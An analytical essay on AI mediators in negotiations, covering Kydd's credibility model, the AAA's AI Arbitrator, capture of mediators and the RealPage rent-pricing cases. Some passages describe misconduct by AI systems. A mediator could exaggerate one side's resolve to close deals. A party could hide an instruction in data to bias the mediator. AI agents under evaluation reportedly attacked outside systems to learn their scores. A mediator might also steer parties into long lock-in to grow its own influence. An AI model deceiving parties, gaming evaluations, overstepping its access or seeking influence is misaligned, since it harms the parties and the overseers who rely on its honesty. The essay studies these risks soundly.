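Parties usually want a mediator with no stake in the dispute. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002) argues that such a mediator may be hard to believe when it advises a party to concede.

Suppose Row holds 0.6 of a resource worth 1, and Column might fight for more. In a war, Row's expected share is 0.4 and its cost is 0.3. Column's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, and only Column knows it. A mediator has evidence about whether this cost is above or below 0.2, which is right 60% of the time. Row decides how much to demand after hearing from the mediator. If Row believes the mediator, Kydd's model gives the following results.

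| What the evidence suggests | What the mediator tells Row | Row's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Column is reluctant to fight** | Column is reluctant | 0.50 | 20% |
| **Column is reluctant to fight** | Column is ready to fight | 0.42 | 3% |
| **Column is ready to fight** | Column is ready to fight | 0.42 | 5% |
| **Column is ready to fight** | Column is reluctant | 0.50 | 30% |

A mediator that cares only about peace will always warn Row that Column is ready to fight, whatever the evidence suggests, because the warning makes war less likely. Row therefore has no reason to believe it. Row can believe a mediator that also wants Row to get a large share, since it would tell Row if a larger demand was likely to succeed. If war also reduces the mediator's payoff by 0.3, the mediator is honest only if it cares between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much about Row's share as Row does.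 A mediator with a stronger bias would encourage Row to demand too much.

Kydd illustrates this with two conflicts. In 1982, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig sympathised with Britain, and Argentina's leaders didn't believe him. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept a deal over Kosovo. Russia's sympathy for Serbia made its warnings about a NATO invasion more believable. But NATO had been bombing Serbia for months, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

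Both sides can believe this mediator and one can still end up worse off. In the example, Row gains about 0.004 on average from the information and Column loses about 0.006, so hiring the mediator isn't a Pareto improvement. Column may accept it anyway, because in Kydd's model a refusal can look like an attempt to hide weakness. The overall chance of war in the example is 12.5% with or without an honest mediator, but with other ranges for Column's cost, the mediator can make war more or less likely.

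Other research gives only mixed support to the idea that bias helps a mediator. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* finds that a mediator trying to persuade two parties to trust each other is ineffective if it is biased towards either side or cares only about cooperation, although wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can help. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, identifies another source of credibility. Democratic governments have more to lose from deception because their media are more likely to expose it. Carnevale and Choi's *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* finds that a mediator closer to one side can succeed, especially if it acts even-handedly.

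An AI mediator may be credible without being biased. Kydd's neutral mediator has a credibility problem because it can choose what to say. A program that must pass on its evidence unchanged doesn't have that choice, and attestation can show the parties that the mediator is running that program. But a language model trained to close as many deals as possible has the same incentive as Kydd's peace-loving mediator to exaggerate the other side's resolve. For the same reason, its operator shouldn't be paid per deal.

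Neutrality matters more when the mediator chooses the terms. A bias towards Row might make advice to Row more believable, but it could also move the price in the computing-time sale from 0.5 to 0.65 without Column noticing. It seems better for Row to have its own AI adviser, which shares its interests and can tell it when to concede, and for a separate, neutral program to set the price.

### Who has accepted AI neutrals

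The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of arbitration, offers one of the first real tests of such trust. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the AAA's AI Arbitrator, launched in 2025 for two-party construction disputes with claims of up to $25,000 that can be decided from documents alone. Both sides have to opt in. The AI summarises the case, the parties correct the summary, and the AI drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and makes the final decision.

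According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026), the system hadn't produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. A voluntary AI mediator would face the same difficulty, since once a dispute has begun, each side may distrust any procedure the other likes.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) promotes the system mainly on cost and speed. Its *AI Arbitrator* page promises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives the association's estimate that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a saving of 40–50%. These figures don't measure whether the AI tends to side with property owners over builders. The developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, and in Mondaq's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An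 AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er warns that such a collection carries the biases of the people who decided those cases. His concern is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of the AI's bias.

Parties can do some testing of their own. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a simulator that lets one side submit its case privately and see how the AI would decide it. A suspicious party could enter the same dispute from both sides and compare the results. But a party could also use the simulator to find the wording that gets the best results, which would favour whoever practised most.

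Experience with AI may make parties more willing to accept an AI mediator. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who didn't. But people who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so the survey can't show that using AI increased their trust.

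Courts may be harder to persuade. As of May 2026, no court had ruled on whether to enforce an award produced with the kind of help the AI Arbitrator gives. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside a different award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors. A record of the AI's draft and every change the arbitrator made to it would be useful evidence.

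## Capture of the mediator and harm to outsiders

A mediator that deserved the parties' trust when they signed up may not deserve it later. Capture means that someone, whether a party, the operator or an outsider, gains control of the mediator, openly or in secret. The Pareto rule stops the captor from taking what the parties already had, but not from taking nearly everything they could have gained.

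### Theft and favouritism

Suppose Row and Column can make a deal worth 10 more to them in total than their baseline, and can divide the 10 however they like. Row secretly controls the mediator.

| What the mediator proposes | Row's gain | Column's gain | Does it pass the Pareto test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An equal split** | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| **Favouritism** | 9.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| **Theft** | 10.1 | −0.1 | No |

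Capture nearly doubles Row's gain. Column could reject the second proposal, but it would then get nothing. It also may not know that the deal is worth 10 in total. If Column thinks the total gain is 0.2, then 0.1 looks like an equal split. After 100 such deals, Row would be 990 better off and Column 10.

If the parties are rivals, favouritism can even leave Column worse off. Suppose Column loses 0.05 for every 1 that Row gains, because Row spends the money to win Column's customers. Row's 9.9 then costs Column about 0.5, five times what Column got from the deal. A mediator that counts only the deal's terms would still approve the deal.

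The rule also applies only to agreements the mediator carries out. A captor could make the mediator find no deals for Column, which would leave Column at its baseline while its rivals moved ahead. The captor could also read the lowest price Column would accept and use it in another negotiation.

### Who could capture it

The operator has the most opportunities to abuse the mediator because it runs the machine. If an agreement between two parties produces a gain of 10, the operator could keep 9.8 as a hidden fee and leave each party 0.1. It could also sell what the parties told it in confidence. The Pareto rule limits the fee to the size of the gain but doesn't prevent the operator from selling secrets. Attestation makes it harder for the operator to change the program, if the hardware is secure.

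A developer can build the bias in before anyone checks the program, and attestation would then confirm that the biased model was running. The developer might favour its own customers, or firms it had invested in. If mediators built on its model divided $1 billion of gains a year, a bias of one percentage point would give the developer's preferred parties an extra $10 million a year. Every deal could still pass the Pareto test, and few parties would lose enough to notice.

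Row could manipulate the model without controlling it or the machine it runs on, by hiding an instruction to favour Row in a sample of data that the model reads. If the model only proposes terms, the worst result is terms that favour Row. But if the model also estimates payoffs, the instruction could make it record a loss of 2 for Column as a gain of 2, and terms that take from Column would pass the test. So even if separate code runs the test, it is safer for each party's own agent to supply that party's payoffs. Column's agent could exaggerate, but the main result would be fewer deals for Column. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation attacked outside systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them. A mediator that decides what each party gets would be at least as tempting a target.

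A state could order the operator to hand over confidential positions, or to block agreements with firms from a hostile country, and forbid it to tell anyone. In the case of the two AI laboratories, a government could learn how long a delay the foreign laboratory would accept. The Pareto rule doesn't prevent either abuse, since reading a message isn't an agreement and blocking an agreement leaves the parties at their baseline. Two operators in different countries could each hold half of the key to the parties' messages, so that neither government could read them alone, but either government could then shut the service down.

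An AI mediator with goals of its own might favor itself even if no one has captured it. Suppose one deal gives each party 5, while another gives each 4.9 and commits them to bring all their disputes to the same mediator for ten years. Both pass the Pareto test, which ignores what the mediator gains. A mediator that had come to value its own influence would choose the second. This is speculative, but a model trained to close as many deals as possible could learn to make the same choice without wanting power, because parties who have to return to it give it more deals to close.

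### Dependence and exit

The right to leave limits how much someone who captures the mediator can take, because a party will leave once the mediator offers it less than it could get elsewhere. But a party's alternatives may get worse as others join.

Suppose Column does business with 20 other firms, and each direct deal is worth 0.4 a year to it. A fair mediator finds terms worth 0.5. Some of the firms then deal only through the mediator, perhaps because they have dismissed the staff who used to negotiate directly. Column can still deal either way. A captured mediator gives Column 0.01 per deal.

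| Firms that deal only through the mediator | Column refuses to use it | Column uses it, and it is fair | Column uses it, and it is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **2** | 7.2 | 8.2 | 7.22 |
| **10** | 4 | 9 | 4.1 |
| **18** | 0.8 | 9.8 | 0.98 |

Capture lowers Column's payoff by about 1 when two firms use the mediator and by almost 9 when 18 do, though Column still does better by staying. Each deal is a Pareto improvement on having no deal with that firm, yet Column's payoff ends up at 0.98, down from 8 before the mediator existed.

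The designer could fix the baseline at the old value of 0.4 per deal. The test would then reject every deal worth 0.01, which would stop the captor from profiting. But Column would still have no deal with those 18 firms, because they no longer negotiate directly. The old baseline would also become less accurate each year as prices and products changed.

Column loses 0.4 for every firm that stops negotiating directly, even if the mediator is honest and Column never joins. Here the others' decision to delegate harms whoever stays out, whereas in the example of the three labs, the one that stayed out could free-ride on the others.

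### Remedies and their costs

Competition between mediators would give Column an alternative. Suppose nine of the 18 firms use one mediator and nine use another. If Column can use both, each mediator controls at most 4.5 of Column's payoff instead of 9. If Column has to choose one, its payoff falls from 9.8 to 5.3, so competition works best when parties can use several mediators at once. Column gains little from switching if both mediators run on the same biased model.

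Competition between mediators can also weaken the rules. Row would prefer a mediator that carries out coerced terms, so mediators that want Row's business have a reason to allow them. Mediators don't need to win over outsiders, because they compete only for the parties' business.

Publishing the rules makes cheating easier to spot, but it also helps a party work out which submission will get it the best result, as Row did with the Pareto Mediator. Audits can check how the mediator applies its rules. Suppose an auditor recalculates each deal with 2% probability. If the mediator has rigged 200 deals, the auditor has a 98% chance of finding at least one, but the chance falls to 18% if it has rigged only ten, and those ten could be the largest. An auditor should therefore check all the biggest deals and sample the rest. The parties also have to let the auditor read their secrets, which makes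 the auditor another target for capture.

A narrow mandate limits the damage a captured mediator can do. A mediator that can only set a price for computing time, and deletes what it reads, is of little use to a captor. But such a mediator can't trade a concession on one issue for one on another. Row and Column could settle their dispute over who owned the computing time only because they could include the dataset swap in the same deal.

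To guarantee Column an exit, the other firms would have to promise to deal directly with anyone who left, on the old terms. A clause allowing Column to leave would not be enough. With that promise, Column could get 8 by leaving, so a captured mediator could take at most 1.8 from it. The firms would have to keep employing negotiators they rarely used. Easy exit can also reduce cooperation, as it did by about half in the ten-round public goods game with a learning mediator.

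Of these remedies, I would start with a narrow mandate and a real option to leave, because they limit the damage even if nobody detects the capture. Audits and published rules help only if someone notices a problem and can act on it.

### When a good deal for the parties harms others

A mediator that is honest and fair to every party can still do harm. Suppose two landlords each own 50 flats in a town, and all 100 are let at $1,000 a month. If both raised the rent to $1,100, five tenants would leave, and the landlords would collect $104,500 instead of $100,000. But each landlord would then cut its rent a little to fill its empty flats, so the increase wouldn't last. A mediator could solve this prisoner's dilemma for the landlords by setting both rents.

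The landlords gain $4,500 a month between them. The 95 remaining tenants pay $9,500 more. If the five who left would have been willing to pay up to $1,050 on average, they lose another $250, so tenants lose $9,750 in total. The agreement is a Pareto improvement for everyone who signed it, but tenants lose more than twice what the landlords gain.

Cooperation between the parties can therefore be collusion against everyone else. Tewolde argues that tests of cooperation mechanisms should ask who benefits and who bears the costs, and proposes a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, similar to the model cards that AI companies publish. The card would list the mechanism's guarantees, the version tested and any safety failures. A mediator's card could also include its effects on people who never delegated to it.

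### The RealPage litigation

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The United States sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave RealPage confidential data on applications, new leases, renewals and occupancy, and the software used these data to recommend rents to competing landlords. The department also alleged that rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents.

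The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), on the property manager Pinnacle, explains how this could hurt renters. Renters usually compare several buildings, and landlords that can't see one another's private data are more likely to compete for them on price. A shared model that draws on all the landlords' data weakens that competition, even if the landlords never talk to each other. Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* reports the department's position that it needs no evidence of direct communication between competitors. It also notes that American appeals courts disagree about when using a common pricing platform breaks the law.

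RealPage mostly recommended rents, so it was closer to an adviser than a mediator. A mediator that set the rents itself could coordinate landlords more reliably, because none of them could quietly undercut the others after delegating.

*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a judge approved a settlement in May 2026 that the government and RealPage had proposed in November 2025. With limited exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. RealPage can't stop landlords from overriding a recommendation, and any limit on rent decreases must apply equally to increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. Multifamily Executive's *RealPage, DOJ Reach Settlement Over Revenue Management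 Software* notes that RealPage paid no penalty or damages and denies wrongdoing.

In a separate case brought by renters, a Tennessee judge approved settlements in October 2026 under which 41 landlords and managers will pay $359.9 million, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The landlords deny breaking the law, and the case against RealPage continues. Scripps News' *Overpay on rent?* reports that the fund covers millions of people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025. Even if only two million people shared it, the average payment would be less than $180 before fees are deducted.

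Neither case has established that the landlords colluded, because the government settled with RealPage without a trial and the court in the renters' case hasn't decided who was right. The litigation is therefore better evidence of how an intermediary could help competitors coordinate than of how much this one raised rents.

The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market. Its store of landlords' data allegedly kept other software companies from competing on their merits unless they made similar agreements with landlords. A mediator that learns from every negotiation could gain the same kind of advantage, which would make competition a weaker remedy for capture.

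Some of the remedies for capture also appear in the government's settlements with landlords. For example, Pinnacle has to let officials inspect the code of its own pricing software. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for another manager, Willow Bridge, bars it from using outside software that requires or rewards accepting the recommended rent, and from agreeing with a competitor to use a particular pricing product.

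That last restriction would be a serious obstacle for a mediator, because parties normally have to agree on which one to use. The limits on private data go further. A confidential mediator is useful because it combines information the parties would never tell each other, and the RealPage settlement restricts combining such information when competitors set their prices. The sensible boundary seems to depend on what the mediator decides. Two rival firms could let it set the price of a patent licence that one sells the other, but not the prices that both charge the public.

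The settlement has critics on both sides. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) mentions objections from a group that favours stronger enforcement. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin (2025) tells landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* they can carry on "mostly with business as usual". If the firm is right, separating the data may do less for renters than the government hopes.

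### Extending the guarantee to outsiders

The simplest way to protect outsiders would be to apply the Pareto test to everyone a deal affects. This would stop the landlords, but also much ordinary business. Suppose Column buys Row's data and uses them to build a better product. A competitor that loses customers as a result is worse off, so the test would block the sale even if the public gained far more than the competitor lost.

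Giving outsiders a veto has the same problem, and mistakes make it worse. At the 5% error rate used earlier for the parties' own vetoes, 50 outsiders would wrongly block 92% of good deals, and 100 would block more than 99%. An outsider the deal doesn't affect could also use a veto to demand payment. If the parties stand to gain 10, the outsider could demand 9 for not blocking the deal, which is similar to Row demanding payment for not attacking.

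It would be better to protect outsiders only from certain kinds of harm, as the test for coerced terms does for parties. The list might include price coordination between competitors, pollution and help with violence, but not losing customers to a better product. For harms that money can repair, the mediator could require the parties to pay compensation. If b is the outcome without the deal, and t_j is the payment to outsider j, the mediator would carry out deal x only if

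u_j(x) + t_j ≥ u_j(b) for every outsider j who suffers a listed harm.

The parties must make these payments from their own gains. If a deal is worth 10 to them and causes 3 worth of listed harm, they can pay 3 and share the remaining 7. The landlords would have to pay tenants $9,750 a month out of a gain of $4,500, so they would drop the plan. Some harms, such as deaths or the overthrow of a government, should rule out a deal no matter how much the parties offer to pay.

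Someone still has to estimate the harm. Outsiders have a reason to exaggerate it, the parties have a reason to play it down, and many of the people affected may never hear about a confidential agreement. A single representative who wrongly blocked 5% of good deals would still block far fewer than 100 separate vetoes would. But that representative would need information, money and protection from capture.

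The RealPage cases show how hard it can be to represent outsiders even in open court. By law, the public had 60 days to comment on the government's settlement. According to the Justice Department's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), the department received eight comments and still considered the settlement adequate. One representative's deal can also limit what another can claim. Koenig (2026), in *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, reports that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can seek fines and court orders but can't claim damages for their residents, because private plaintiffs had already made deals barring such claims.

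A public regulator seems the best choice for prices, since it can demand evidence and doesn't need to find every renter. An AI system could help by reading each proposed agreement and flagging who might lose from it. This system should be separate from the mediator, because the mediator's clients are the parties. It would also need a way to report a harmful deal without publishing all the terms.

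### Building some of these tools and not others

In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the research group Forethought warns that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against the rest of society and that a small group could use them to plot a coup. Forethought is most worried about confidential tools. It also suggests that people may become more selfish if automated systems replace the social ties that now hold agreements together.

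Secrecy and conditional commitment would both help conspirators. Today, someone who sounds out a colleague about a coup risks being reported if the colleague is loyal. A confidential mediator could reveal who was willing only after enough people had said yes, so the first to volunteer would no longer face the greatest risk. People organising a strike, or resistance to the coup, could use the mediator in the same way.

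If only a small group had access to a good mediator, its members could coordinate quickly while their opponents still had to rely on meetings and phone calls. *The coup that arrived early*, a LessWrong post, quotes a 2025 Forethought report in which Davidson and colleagues warn that company heads or officials could demand exclusive access to advanced AI on grounds of security or productivity. The post argues that Glasswing, an AI rollout limited to a closed network of selected partners, is this kind of exclusive access, even if it is well designed.

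Forethought still favours building some of these tools. It argues that the benefits are very large and that better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to advanced AI, since companies that can't coordinate may feel forced to race. It also expects someone to build the tools anyway, so careful people who start early can influence which versions appear and who gets them. It adds that large groups could use the tools to defend themselves against small ones.

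The argument from inevitability is the weakest of these. Even if someone will eventually build a confidential mediator, building one sooner gives regulators less time to prepare, and a careful developer can't control what others do with its ideas. The defence argument depends on who adopts the tools first. Forethought itself expects governments and whole societies to adopt them more slowly than businesses, which could leave the public at a disadvantage when it most needs to respond.

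Forethought favours being selective about which tools to develop, although it isn't yet confident about which are best. It sees little potential for misuse in transparent tools that help a group discuss a decision, or in widely available tools that help people find weaknesses in an organisation's rules. Starting with a confidential mediator between a few powerful parties would be much riskier. Developers could make such a mediator safer by offering it to everyone on the same terms and by telling a regulator who is using it and what for, even if the contents of the agreements stay secret. Some honest users, such as two firms discussing a merger, would object to this reporting, and a hostile government could use the reports to find its critics.
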